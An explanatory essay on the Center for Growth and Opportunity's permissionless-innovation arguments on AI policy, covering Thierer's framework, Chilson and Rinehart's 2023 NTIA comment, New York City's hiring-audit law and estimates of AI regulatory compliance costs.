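# The Center for Growth and Opportunity and Permissionless Innovation in AI Policy

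## Permissionless innovation at Mercatus and the founding of CGO, 2010 to 2018

The Center for Growth and Opportunity (CGO) is a research center that opened in 2017 at Utah State University in Logan. Its staff train students, do economic research and write for policymakers on subjects from public lands to technology. Its authors argue that the law should allow artificial intelligence (AI) by default, and that governments should regulate it only where someone has shown a specific failure that markets and existing law cannot fix. The idea came from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University in Virginia, where Adam Thierer had written a book about it under the name "permissionless innovation."

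### A center at the university but outside it

Under Utah State University's *Affiliation Agreement* (2017), the Center for Growth and Opportunity (CGO) is a separate nonprofit corporation licensed to put "at Utah State University" in its name, although CGO describes itself on its *About* page as founded "within" the university's Jon M. Huntsman School of Business. CGO hires its own staff. The university's president and business dean approve new board members. They also nominate a professor as academic director, whom the center's own director must accept. The center's mission under the agreement is to explore "the scientific foundations of the interaction between individuals, business, and government." It may not back candidates or try to influence legislation.

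The university's trustees approved the affiliation in a seven-minute meeting on 6 May 2017. Their resolution, in Utah State University's *Minutes of the Special Meeting* (2017), describes the costs as "primarily funded" by a gift from the Charles Koch Foundation, the industrialist's grant-making body. The public announcement, Utah State University's *USU Huntsman School of Business Receives $50 Million Gift*, gives only the combined sum from the Koch and Huntsman foundations. According to *Koch Foundation to fund new research institution at USU*, in the student newspaper The Utah Statesman, each foundation gave $25 million. Huntsman's share went to a scholarship program for business undergraduates, and Koch's went to CGO and to six new professors.

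Students protested, and some professors voiced concern. The liberal news site ThinkProgress reported in *New center stokes fears that Utah university is becoming 'Koch U'* that the foundation would pay $2.5 million a year for ten years. That figure probably overstates what the center itself received, since the same gift paid for university faculty. The foundation had no veto over professors but could withhold a year's money if it disliked the research. CGO's published policy, *Academic Integrity*, denies its supporters any influence over projects or findings. Both accounts can be true, because a funder with no say over a paper can still decline to pay for the next one. That possibility is a good reason to check the center's arguments, but not to dismiss them without checking.

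### Thierer's two defaults

Thierer worked at Mercatus from 2010 to 2022 and then at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) starts with what he calls "the permission question," which is whether inventors must get approval from public officials before they release an invention. He sees two answers. Under the precautionary principle, the law may hold back a new technology until its makers show it is safe. Under permissionless innovation, people may try new technologies and business models by default, and society deals with problems as they appear.

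The two rules put the burden of proof on different people. A precautionary regulator waits for the inventor to prove safety, while Thierer wants whoever favors a restriction to make "a compelling case" that serious harm will follow. The two rules also differ in timing. Licenses, required tests and bans are ex ante rules, which apply before a product reaches anyone. Lawsuits and enforcement actions are ex post remedies, which follow an injury. Thierer would rely almost entirely on ex post remedies.

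Much of Thierer's case rests on opportunity cost, the value of the products, firms and research that a rule prevents. He borrows the point from Frédéric Bastiat, a nineteenth-century French economist who separated the effects of a policy that people see from those they don't. Faulty products get news coverage, but people don't notice when a rule keeps a useful one off the market. Thierer argues that a legislature that plans for every bad outcome therefore gives up benefits it cannot observe, and that fear of the worst case "means that best-case scenarios will never come about."

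The expanded edition of Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2016) illustrates this with the story of Free World Dialup, an American internet telephone service. In the early 2000s, the company asked the Federal Communications Commission to confirm that telecom rules did not cover it, and the commission took 18 months to agree. Skype's foreign founders did not ask for permission, gained a two-year head start and won the market. Free World Dialup eventually closed. Thierer has the story from the company's own lawyer, and it supports his argument less than he wants, because the delay ruined one firm but callers still got free internet telephony from Skype.

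Thierer thinks that even a well-informed regulator could not sort good inventions from bad in advance, because the necessary knowledge does not exist until people have used an invention and found out what it is good for. He criticizes a 2013 speech in which Edith Ramirez, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told companies not to keep personal data just in case it proved useful. He replies that translation tools, traffic maps and fraud detection depend on data, and that often somebody found a new use for data a company already had.

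However, an official who cannot foresee harms cannot rule them out, and neither can the inventor. Thierer resolves this uncertainty in favor of innovation by claiming that its benefits "almost always outweigh" the drawbacks because people adapt. His evidence is a series of panics that faded, over the telegraph, the Kodak camera, caller ID, radio-frequency tags and the advertisements in Gmail. These are all information technologies, and their critics mostly feared lost privacy and bad manners. They offer little evidence about a product that could injure a great many people at once.

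Thierer has a better argument about physical danger, which he takes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky held that people become safer by trying things and correcting their mistakes. A society that demands "trial without error" gives up that learning, and it also keeps existing hazards that might have been replaced by something less dangerous. Thierer's example is driverless cars. When he wrote, more than 30,000 people a year were dying on American roads, and driver error was thought to lie behind over 90 percent of crashes. Delaying driverless cars therefore means more deaths if they turn out to be safer than drivers, which the trials have to establish.

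Thierer relies mostly on existing law instead of prior approval. Under tort law, a company that sells a dangerous product can be made to pay for the damage through claims for negligence, defective design or failure to warn, which gives it a reason to make the product safer. Contract law holds firms to their promises. The FTC can act against an unfair practice when it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that its benefits do not outweigh. Thierer also counts on softer pressures such as labels, online safety education, industry codes, bad press and social disapproval, like shushing someone who uses a phone in a cinema. If lawmakers still want a rule for a new technology, he would require it to pass a benefit-cost test and expire within two years unless they renew it. This approach assumes that the victim survives to sue and that the defendant can pay.

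### The internet as the worked case

Thierer's main example is American internet policy in the 1990s. Before then, the network was closed to commerce. He quotes a 1982 handbook from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which warned students that commercial email over ARPAnet, the internet's government-run ancestor, was "both anti-social and illegal." He thinks the people behind the ban probably meant well but could not picture what they were preventing, which became visible only when the ban ended.

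The federal government then made several choices that Thierer reads as one policy. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 left the internet free of the rules that governed broadcasters and telephone companies. Section 230 of that act shielded websites from most liability for what their users post. In 1997 the Clinton administration published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which called for the private sector to lead and for a legal environment that was "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple." A year later Congress barred discriminatory taxes on the internet. Founders went on to start search engines, online shops and social networks without needing anyone's approval.

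This is a strong argument for letting people experiment, but it supports Thierer's whole scheme less well, because Section 230 removes much of the ex post liability he relies on everywhere else. He answers that victims should pursue the user who wronged them, and that fear of lawsuits would have stopped anyone from building open platforms. He may be right, but it would still mean the platforms grew with neither prior approval nor much of the liability that is supposed to replace it. In the 2016 edition, Thierer also blames European precaution for Europe having far fewer technology giants than America. Europe's many languages and smaller supply of venture capital would also explain some of that gap.

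### The exception for catastrophe

Readers of the first edition kept asking Thierer when precaution makes sense, so he added a section in 2016 to answer them. He writes that permissionless innovation should remain the norm, but that some cases could call for "at least a light version of the precautionary principle," namely those that carry "the threat of tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic harm." An accompanying table adds a fifth quality, "highly probable." Precaution generally makes no sense, according to the table's opposite column, for harms that are improbable, intangible, reversible, trivial or distant, or that have an "unclear timeline." His examples of justified precaution are government limits on owning uranium and bazookas. He also allows that human cloning and genetic experiments deserve more caution than most inventions, since they bear on what it means to be human.

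Thierer refers to scenarios that "meet those criteria," which suggests that a harm must have every quality on the list at once. On that reading, an enormous and irreversible disaster would not qualify if experts gave it a five percent chance or expected it in twenty years. His own example of uranium doesn't fit so strict a test well. Few owners of uranium would ever build a bomb, and governments restrict it because of the harm a rare owner could do. If uranium qualifies, then a large enough harm must be able to qualify even when it is unlikely, and the exception is a good deal wider than the table implies. The later dispute over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is about dangers of this kind, which would be grave but whose likelihood and timing are uncertain.

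Thierer recommends benefit-cost analysis for hard cases and adds a fair warning from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that steps to prevent one catastrophe can cause another. The analysis helps when someone can estimate the odds, but otherwise multiplying a vast loss by a guessed probability gives a result no more reliable than the guess.

One objection to Thierer's book is that its two defaults are a false choice and that it caricatures precaution. He defines precaution as holding inventions back until their developers "can prove that they will not cause any harm," a test that even aspirin would fail. Many defenders of the principle ask for much less. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, probably its best-known statement, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A person can accept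 that and still let almost every gadget go on sale without a license.

Thierer partly answers this criticism. He says his position is not absolutist and calls it "an aspirational goal." His last chapter places responses to risk on a continuum that runs from outright prohibition to anticipatory regulation, such as licensing, then to what he calls resiliency, meaning education, labels and self-regulation, and finally to adaptation, in which people learn to live with a risk by trial and error. The continuum answers the charge that he poses a false choice. It answers the charge of caricature less fully, since he still groups every ban and license under a mindset he describes as fear of the future. Rhetoric aside, his exception for catastrophe resembles the Rio rule with a much higher threshold. He and a moderate defender of precaution disagree about how much evidence should trigger a rule and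 who has to produce it.

### Koopman and the protected incumbent

Christopher Koopman, who directed the technology policy program at Mercatus, approached the subject differently. In 2015 he wrote with Thierer and the economist Matthew Mitchell about the sharing economy, the online services through which people rent out cars, rooms and other things they are not using. They focused less on the danger of the new services than on whom the old rules protect.

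Taxi licensing is usually defended as a remedy for a market failure, a situation in which voluntary exchange predictably gives a worse result than is attainable. Here the cause is information asymmetry, because a passenger at the curb knows far less about the driver than the driver does. Economists call an extreme form of this the "lemons problem," in which buyers who cannot judge quality refuse to pay for it and good sellers leave the market. In another 2015 paper, Koopman, Thierer and two colleagues argued that online ratings solve this problem. Thierer makes the wider argument in his book, much of which he adapted from articles like these. He argues that ratings serve the purpose licenses were meant to serve, and that apps make it easier to find a willing trader. The old licensing requirements, price controls and service areas, in his view, can keep newcomers out, and regulators captured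 by the established firms see no reason to drop them. When a taxi company complains that Uber faces lighter rules, Thierer recommends lightening the taxi company's rules, which he calls "deregulating down."

Ratings help with problems a customer can notice, such as a rude driver or a dirty flat. They do much less about externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside the deal, such as a neighbor kept awake by a holiday rental. The point about incumbents still holds, and it applies to AI more easily than most of what Thierer says about gadgets. A license that a large developer can afford and a start-up cannot would protect the developer from competition, as taxi permits protected cab companies.

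Thierer says little about AI in the book, mentioning it among future technologies and treating stories of killer robots as one more dystopia. He answers fears of mass unemployment by arguing that employment has grown over two centuries of mechanization. The closest he comes to a worked example is driverless cars, where he trusts product-liability law to deal with crashes as they happen. In 2017, Mercatus published *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, a paper in which Thierer and two co-authors recommended permissionless innovation as the default for AI as a whole.

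In spring 2018 Koopman left for Utah to become senior director of strategy and research at the Center for Growth and Opportunity. Critics of the Koch gift took the appointment as a bad sign; faculty members and watchdog groups had told ThinkProgress they feared CGO would become the next Mercatus. CGO did start from the same premises as Mercatus, at least on technology policy. Koopman seemed pleased to be away from Washington, saying in the announcement of his hiring that policymakers in cities and states were in many ways "taking the lead."

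## The case CGO authors made on AI in 2023

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by the following spring several parts of the federal government were asking what to do about AI. In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and the internet, asked the public how to develop "a productive AI accountability ecosystem," meaning audits, impact assessments, certifications and similar tools that might show whether an AI system deserves trust. Neil Chilson and Will Rinehart, both senior research fellows at CGO, replied on 12 June with their *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* (2023). The comment, which several state think tanks cosigned, is the fullest version of the case that CGO authors made that year.

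Both men had written about automated decisions before. Chilson, a lawyer and computer scientist, had been the FTC's acting chief technologist, according to a biography published by the Senate Rules Committee. In 2022, before joining CGO, he wrote a paper against "algorithmic fairness" regulations. Technology Liberation Front's *On Pausing AI* (2023) lists the paper as joint work with Thierer. Rinehart had told NTIA in March 2023 that some definitions of fairness are incompatible with each other.

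### Markets as the main source of accountability

NTIA had defined AI broadly enough to cover nearly all significant software. Chilson and Rinehart point out that companies have sold such software for decades, and argue that markets, backed by general laws and social norms, have held them accountable. NTIA had mentioned the marketplace only once, as something that would benefit from more accountability, and they think this gets the relationship backward.

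They describe five ways the market puts pressure on AI companies. Competition lets dissatisfied customers leave, so a law firm whose drafting software invents court cases can cancel and buy from a rival. Potential customers learn of such failures through the company's reputation. Existing customers use reviews and ratings to tell the company what to fix. Customers can also refuse to pay more than they think the product is worth, which limits what the company can charge. Finally, some customers want to know how a company handles their data, which gives it a reason to be transparent and lets customers hold it to what it promises. Investors and business clients apply similar pressure.

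All of this works well when the buyer can judge the product and suffers when it fails. It works badly for tenant-screening software, because the landlord who buys it may not mind if it wrongly turns people away. Chilson and Rinehart accept the general point and name externalities and information asymmetry as the two market failures most relevant to AI, since an AI system's decisions may affect people who never use it, and buyers may lack the expertise to judge it. In a footnote, they set aside two other standard market failures. They see no evidence of concentrated market power in AI, and they say AI tools are not public goods because a seller can exclude people who do not pay. That is true of the tools but less true of knowledge about their dangers. Anyone can use that knowledge once a researcher publishes it, so companies have less reason to pay for it.

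They add that a market failure may not last, because it is also a business opportunity. They cite the new firms already selling AI certifications in 2023 as evidence that companies and consumers wanted proof of quality. This is fair evidence about what buyers wanted, but weak evidence about the rejected tenant, who is not a customer of anyone involved.

### The test for a new rule

Chilson and Rinehart argue that a market failure is necessary but not sufficient to justify government action, and that a regulator must first demonstrate the failure. "It is not enough to hypothesize a potential issue," they write, although in the same sentence they accept a showing of its "likely existence." A regulator could act before anyone is hurt if tests and reasoning are enough to show that a failure is likely, but if that showing requires a record of injuries, the test rules out almost any ex ante rule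 for a new technology.

Next, the government must show that its remedy would improve on the market's result. Chilson and Rinehart warn that "the medicine is often a placebo," citing research on online privacy. In one experiment, simpler privacy notices did not significantly change what people understood or how willing they were to share information. In other research, people who felt more in control of their data often disclosed more information, and riskier information. These results are evidence against disclosure as a remedy, but weaker evidence against a rule that bans a practice or requires a safety test, since neither depends on consumers reading anything.

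The benefits must then exceed the costs, including indirect ones such as lost efficiency. (Rinehart later tried to put figures on compliance costs.) The last requirement is that the rule have few side effects, and here Chilson and Rinehart worry most about damage to the market's own accountability. They describe four ways a mandate could do it:

- It can distort market signals, for example when fixed rules on advertising stop companies from finding better ways to explain a new AI service.
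- It can reduce competition, because a large company can afford compliance more easily than a new one, and customers then have fewer places to go.
- It can misplace incentives, so that staff work on "box-checking" for the regulator when they could be improving the product.
- It can invite regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to protect themselves.

The points about competition and capture are Koopman's argument about taxi licenses applied to software.

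Most of this test is ordinary federal practice. Chilson and Rinehart draw it from a 1993 executive order on regulation and from Circular A-4, the White House budget office's 2003 guidance to agencies. They go further than the guidance in one respect, because Circular A-4 also recognizes purposes other than correcting market failure. These include forbidding discrimination and protecting privacy, two of the most common reasons people give for regulating AI.

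They don't object to audits either. They think audits, impact assessments and certifications can win customers, and that a company that adopts them voluntarily can change them as the technology changes. However, companies have the least reason to commission a voluntary audit when they have serious problems to hide.

### Existing laws and disagreeing auditors

Chilson and Rinehart want officials to check what existing law covers before writing new law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination, whether by a manager or a program. The Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbid discrimination in housing and lending. Chilson and Rinehart also list two remedies that Thierer relied on, product liability claims and the FTC's consumer-protection powers. In April 2023, the FTC and three other federal agencies had jointly declared that their existing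 powers apply to automated systems. Chilson and Rinehart agree that it makes sense to consider new standards or statutes where no existing law covers a clearly problematic use of AI.

The list is a good answer to the claim that no laws apply to AI. But people need to know what happened to them before they can sue, and a job applicant screened out by a program usually learns only that the employer chose someone else.

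Their case against mandatory audits also rests on a study in which 73 research teams used the same survey data from many countries to test whether immigration reduces public support for government social programs. Some teams found a large negative effect and others a large positive one, and their choices of method explained very little of the difference. Chilson and Rinehart cite similar disagreements among analysts over brain scans and over whether soccer referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. They conclude that auditors will struggle to agree about AI too.

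The comparison holds for a loose question, such as whether a system is fair. It is weaker for an audit that specifies the calculation in advance, since two auditors with the same data and formula should get the same number. The argument also weakens the case for the voluntary audits that Chilson and Rinehart recommend, and it makes their own test harder to apply. If 73 teams cannot agree on the direction of an effect, a regulator will seldom be able to convince everyone that there is a market failure.

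Their other example is flawed. In 2022 the Justice Department got Meta, Facebook's parent company, to drop a tool called Special Ad Audience from housing ads. Chilson and Rinehart say nobody had formally shown that the tool discriminated, and they cite "follow-up research" suggesting that the change did little. But the paper they cite first appeared in 2019, so it cannot show what happened after Meta withdrew the tool. It examined Special Ad Audience, which Facebook had built as a less biased replacement for an older tool, and found that removing demographic data from a system's inputs can fail to remove the bias. That is evidence of a problem with the tool before the department acted.

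Chilson and Rinehart are stricter about the government's own AI. Citizens cannot switch to a competing tax office, so public agencies lack the quick feedback that disciplines businesses. Chilson and Rinehart therefore want mechanisms that check government AI against the Constitution and privacy law, involve the public, and give inspectors general and congressional committees the information they need. A state audit in New York has borne out their concern. City & State (2026) reported that the audit found New York City relied on its agencies to self-report which AI tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual report had documented a record number of these tools.

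The principle applies more broadly than Chilson and Rinehart apply it. If people need outside oversight of a system because they cannot take their business elsewhere, job applicants have a similar claim to oversight, since they did not choose the employer's software.

### New York's hiring law under the test

New York City had just begun to regulate such software. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced from July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The main measure is the impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool passes 50 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio.

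In July 2023 a CGO op-ed, *Republicans are wrongly abandoning AI leadership to Democrats*, attacked the law. CGO's copy has no byline, but the writer mentions a poll by "my organization" and so presumably worked at the center. The writer agrees that employers should not use AI to discriminate, but complains that "the fine print is all costly mandates and government threats." The writer spends most of the article scolding Republican politicians for losing their optimism about technology and does not estimate the law's cost, so Chilson and Rinehart's test is a better way to judge the law than the op-ed.

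On the first step, the law has a plausible market failure to correct. Employers buy the software but applicants bear its mistakes, which is an externality, and applicants rarely know enough about the tool to complain. Title VII already forbids the discrimination itself, and the city's law added information that might help someone detect it.

The law does much worse on the second step. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only nineteen published audits in the first six months, and notes that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. They call the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no audit is breaking the law or has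 no tool the law covers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) still describes the law's efficacy as limited for this reason.

The published audits also have problems. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that city rules leave open whether an auditor should examine only the software or the whole hiring process around it. For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023) shows that this can miss bias elsewhere in the range. Two groups might clear the median equally often while one of them almost never reaches the top tenth, a serious problem if the employer interviews only the top tenth. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* adds that the city's guidance appears to let auditors merge data from different jobs and even different employers, so a tool that favors men for one job and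 women for another could look balanced.

Official enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, says that the city received two complaints in two years and found one problem in its review of 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations.

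Nobody in this literature has a good estimate for the third step, whether benefits exceed costs. With so few employers taking part, both were probably small. The worry about box-checking as a side effect looks justified, because an employer can satisfy the law by publishing a ratio and changing nothing. Most employers could apparently ignore the rule, so Chilson and Rinehart's "placebo" is closer than the op-ed's picture of a crushing mandate. Still, their test doesn't show whether the city should repeal the law or define its coverage properly and enforce it. The city has chosen enforcement. By November 2026 the responsible agency had a larger budget and a commissioner from the FTC, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) was advising companies to inventory their hiring tools.

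### Against the six-month pause

Chilson had taken a harder line in May 2023. That spring, more than 30,000 people, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training the most powerful AI systems for six months. On 16 May, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for a body to license AI developers. USA Today published the reply, *Pausing AI development would be a mistake. Congress shouldn't meddle* (2023), a few days later. CGO's copy again names no author, but Chilson's Senate Rules Committee biography lists it among his publications and mentions no co-author. He wanted Congress, rather than the laboratories, to pause for "at least one year," and federal agencies to hold off on new rules too.

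He argued that the government does not know enough about AI to regulate it. He noted that senators at the hearing kept comparing AI with social media, although self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and support chatbots have little in common with one another and even less with social media. This is a good reason to regulate uses separately, but it does not show that development is safe in the meantime. The people who signed the letter started from the same uncertainty and concluded that the laboratories should wait.

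Chilson also warned that AI moves so fast that a policy could be out of date within a month and might block inventions nobody had yet imagined. This argument is persuasive against detailed technical rules, but general standards last longer, and the laws in the NTIA comment are mostly general standards. Courts can apply a ban on discrimination, for example, to software that the ban's drafters never imagined.

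On licensing, he predicted that required permits and tests would give the leading companies "a government-created moat" against competitors. Open-source developers, who release their work for anyone to use and alter, would be "left in the cold," since they often have no legal department and no control over later versions. This is the best argument in the piece, and it gained some force because the head of a leading company was asking for licenses. But Altman had proposed licensing only above a capability threshold, which would have exempted most small developers. How high to set such a threshold became a central question in later disputes, including one over licensing in 2026.

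Chilson's examples of the harm a pause would do are less convincing. He cites the machine-learning systems that Google used to block 1.43 million apps that broke its policies and that Apple used to disable fraudulent accounts. The letter covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, so both companies could have kept using and improving those filters during the pause.

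### Polls and other commentary

CGO's other commentary that year was more varied. Titles on its news page include *Let's use AI to clean up government* and *Christians shouldn't fear AI, they should partner with it*. Phil Longstreet's *Embracing AI means we must mitigate risk*, written for Fox Business, puts the risks to companies, consumers and society first in its case for adopting AI. Chilson argued in National Review that the FTC's investigation of ChatGPT threatened free speech. Two months earlier, he and Rinehart had pointed NTIA to the FTC as an existing source of accountability. These positions are compatible, since an agency can have the right powers and misuse them, but a system that depends on ex post enforcement needs enforcers to open cases.

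The center also polled 1,000 American adults in June 2023, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. In the center's *CGO Abundance Poll* (2023), 48 percent thought AI was at least somewhat important to the country's economic success. In *A new poll reveals what Americans fear about AI taking their jobs* (2023), Taylor Barkley reports that four in five respondents were at least somewhat worried that AI would displace Americans' jobs in general, yet three in five were not worried at all about their own. Barkley, who had argued in 2020 that automation often brings cheaper and better goods, suggests this is because people know the hidden complexity of their own work, but allows that they may also underestimate what AI can do.

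Barkley does not mention that more respondents than in 2022 wanted the government to favor safety over innovation, the opposite of what CGO's authors were recommending. The center did not test its results for statistical significance, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

### What developers do not know, and NTIA's reply

The most damaging concession in the NTIA comment is in a footnote. Chilson and Rinehart write that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can show "emergent behavior," so that their providers "may not fully understand" how a model reaches some of its results. They say this may complicate the analysis of information asymmetry but don't develop the point.

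Warranties, ratings and certificates can narrow an ordinary information asymmetry because the seller has knowledge to pass on, but a developer who does not understand the model has none. Someone has to produce that knowledge through testing, and a company racing its rivals may not wait for the results. Markets would still punish a bad model, but only after it failed in public. That delay is tolerable for a clumsy chatbot but much less so for the grave and irreversible harms that Thierer had treated as an exception, which Chilson and Rinehart do not discuss.

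NTIA instead recommended, in its *AI Accountability Policy Report* of March 2024, that the government require independent audits and regulatory inspections of high-risk AI models and systems. It also called for better disclosure, common guidelines for auditors, and work on who should be liable when AI causes harm. Common guidelines would partly answer the objection that auditors disagree, although New York's experience suggests that a badly chosen measure can be as much of a problem as an inconsistent one.

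As Chilson and Rinehart had pointed out, NTIA cannot issue binding rules. The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without turning the recommendation into a general audit requirement. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day and soon told agencies to review the policies made under it. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced the Biden-era instructions for the government's own AI systems but still told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to assess its effects. Federal policy was then close to the position Chilson and Rinehart took in 2023, with formal checks on the government's own AI and no general audit mandate for private developers.

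## Estimates of what AI regulation costs, 2020 to 2026

The test Chilson and Rinehart gave NTIA requires a rule's benefits to exceed its costs, so applying it requires an estimate of those costs. Compliance cost is the time and money a firm spends to meet a rule, such as a lawyer's hours or a consultant's bill. An accountant could in principle work it out from a firm's payroll. Nobody keeps records of the opportunity cost that worried Thierer, so economists estimate it by comparing the real economy with an imagined one that has fewer rules.

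### A growth model of federal rules

The best-known comparison of this kind is *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations*, which Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto released as a Mercatus working paper in 2016 and published in an economics journal in 2020. They measured regulation with RegData, a database that counts five terms in the Code of Federal Regulations: "shall," "must," "may not," "required" and "prohibited." Software then estimates from the surrounding text which industries each passage concerns.

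The three economists put these counts into a model in which growth comes from firms investing in better products and methods, and from new firms entering the market. Using data on 22 industries from 1977 to 2012, they estimated how investment and entry changed as an industry's restrictions increased. They then ran the model with the rules frozen at their 1980 level. In this simulation, growth was about 0.8 percentage points a year faster, and by 2012 output was roughly a quarter larger.

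This approach can account for forgone investment, which a survey of compliance departments would miss. It also allows for rules that are harmless individually but costly together. The Regulatory Review's *Considering Cumulative Regulatory Costs in Economic Analysis* (2019) cites the working paper as an example of newer methods and reports the Congressional Research Service's doubts about older "top-down" estimates.

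Counting restrictions is a crude measure, because a duty to keep a receipt and a ban on building a factory each count as one. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because trade and computers were changing the same industries in those decades, and legislators often write rules for an industry already in trouble. Output leaves out much of what rules are meant to achieve, such as cleaner air and fewer deaths. The data stop in 2012, so the model does not cover any particular AI law.

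The White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform*, a chapter of the 2026 Economic Report of the President, repeats the figure and puts the lost output at about $5.4 trillion in 2024 dollars. The chapter also estimates that repealing the Biden administration's rules would raise annual growth by 0.29 percentage points for 20 years. According to a footnote, this estimate treats every dollar of regulatory cost as pure loss and assumes that the rules bring no market benefits, an assumption "surely violated in practice," but it also ignores the productivity gains that Coffey and colleagues would expect from deregulation.

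The chapter then raises the estimate to 0.78 points, relying on the economist Casey Mulligan's argument that agencies often count only paperwork hours and miss the wider costs. His point about opportunity cost is fair, but the growth figure rises almost in proportion to the assumed cost of the rules, so it seems to rest on the same assumption that the rules have no benefits.

### Rinehart's simulated compliance officers

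Rinehart instead estimated hours of work at a single company. He had moved to the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. In March 2025, for *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) prompted three language models, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours a company would need to meet a rule in the first year and in each later year.

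He tried this on three proposed rules. One, from California's privacy agency, required businesses to write a risk assessment before handling personal information in ways that could seriously threaten privacy. Another California rule required businesses to tell people when automated technology would make significant decisions about them, and to let them opt out. The third, a federal proposal, required quarterly reports from companies with the most powerful AI models or computing clusters.

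After talking to people in the industry, the state's economists estimated that the risk assessments would take 120 hours in the first year, which they valued at $56.40 an hour. The table applies that wage to each estimate of the hours.

| Risk assessment, one company | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Official estimate | 120 hours ($6,768) | 18–36 hours ($1,015–$2,030) |
| ChatGPT | 90–250 hours ($5,076–$14,100) | 40–150 hours ($2,256–$8,460) |
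| Claude and Grok | 400–580 hours ($22,560–$32,712) | 150–240 hours ($8,460–$13,536) |

Over ten years, before discounting, the official estimates of hours imply a cost of about $16,000 to $25,000 for one company, while Claude's and Grok's estimates imply $99,000 to $155,000. More than three-quarters of the higher cost comes after the first year.

The estimate also depends on the wage. The $56.40 is a simple average of the hourly pay of an office clerk, a compliance officer and a lawyer, which assumes each does a third of the work. Rinehart points out that many small businesses would have to hire outside consultants. At the $148 an hour he found for cybersecurity specialists, the official 120 hours would cost $17,760. Changing who does the work can therefore change the estimate nearly as much as using Claude's estimate of the hours instead of the state's.

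Rinehart's results are more mixed than his conclusion that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than officials did. For the first year of the automated-decision rule, the state estimated 240 to 360 hours. Claude and Grok estimated 450 to 730, but ChatGPT estimated 80 to 300. For the federal reports, Rinehart puts the official figure at 333 hours per company, compared with 280 from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude. He got 333 by dividing the Commerce Department's total of 5,000 hours by 15 companies, but the department expected anywhere from zero to 15. With five companies, the figure would be 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's estimate.

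He has good reason to distrust official estimates. A 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found one paperwork estimate that was as much as $270 million too low and another that was more than 12 million hours too high, so the errors are not all in the direction he suspects.

The method's main weakness is the lack of observed hours to check the answers against. Rinehart took the idea from a 2024 experiment by Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 people, built a simulated version of each, and measured how well the simulations matched them, but his simulated officers had no real counterparts. Agreement between Claude and Grok is weak confirmation, because both models learned from much of the same text and could share its mistakes. The models' answers can serve as little more than the "gut check" Rinehart calls them, and he describes all the estimates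 as "heroic."

Rinehart's ten-year totals for the whole economy are about ten times too large, which suggests a calculation error. If all 52,326 businesses covered by California's privacy law spent $6,768 on a risk assessment, the first year would cost $354 million. Rinehart accepts the state's assumption that each later year costs 15 to 30 percent as much as the first, so the ten-year total cannot exceed about $1.3 billion. He reports $8 billion to $12 billion. His estimates of hours and costs per company do not depend on these totals.

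In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (June 2025), Rinehart used a similar method on New York's RAISE Act, a bill to regulate developers of frontier models. Estimates from the models Rinehart used range from 1,070 to 2,810 hours of compliance work in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 a year afterwards. Rinehart compares the first-year burden to a full-time employee. Even if lawyers did all 2,810 hours at the California wage of $100.61, the work would cost about $283,000. The law was aimed at models that cost at least $100 million to train, so this would be less than 0.3 percent of the cost of training one. The estimates therefore give little support to the worry that paperwork would drive such developers out, although they leave out delays and fines. They also predate the final law, as New York amended the act in 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the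 law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### California's final figures

California finished its own rules in September 2025, after narrowing them in response to public comments. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* lowers the estimated ten-year cost of the full package from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. Mandatory cybersecurity audits account for 71 percent of the lower figure, risk assessments for $621 million, and the automated-decision rules for $448 million. The agency cut its estimate of the hours needed for a risk assessment by 10 percent because it had dropped some of the required contents, but the only basis it gives for the number is its own "knowledge and expertise."

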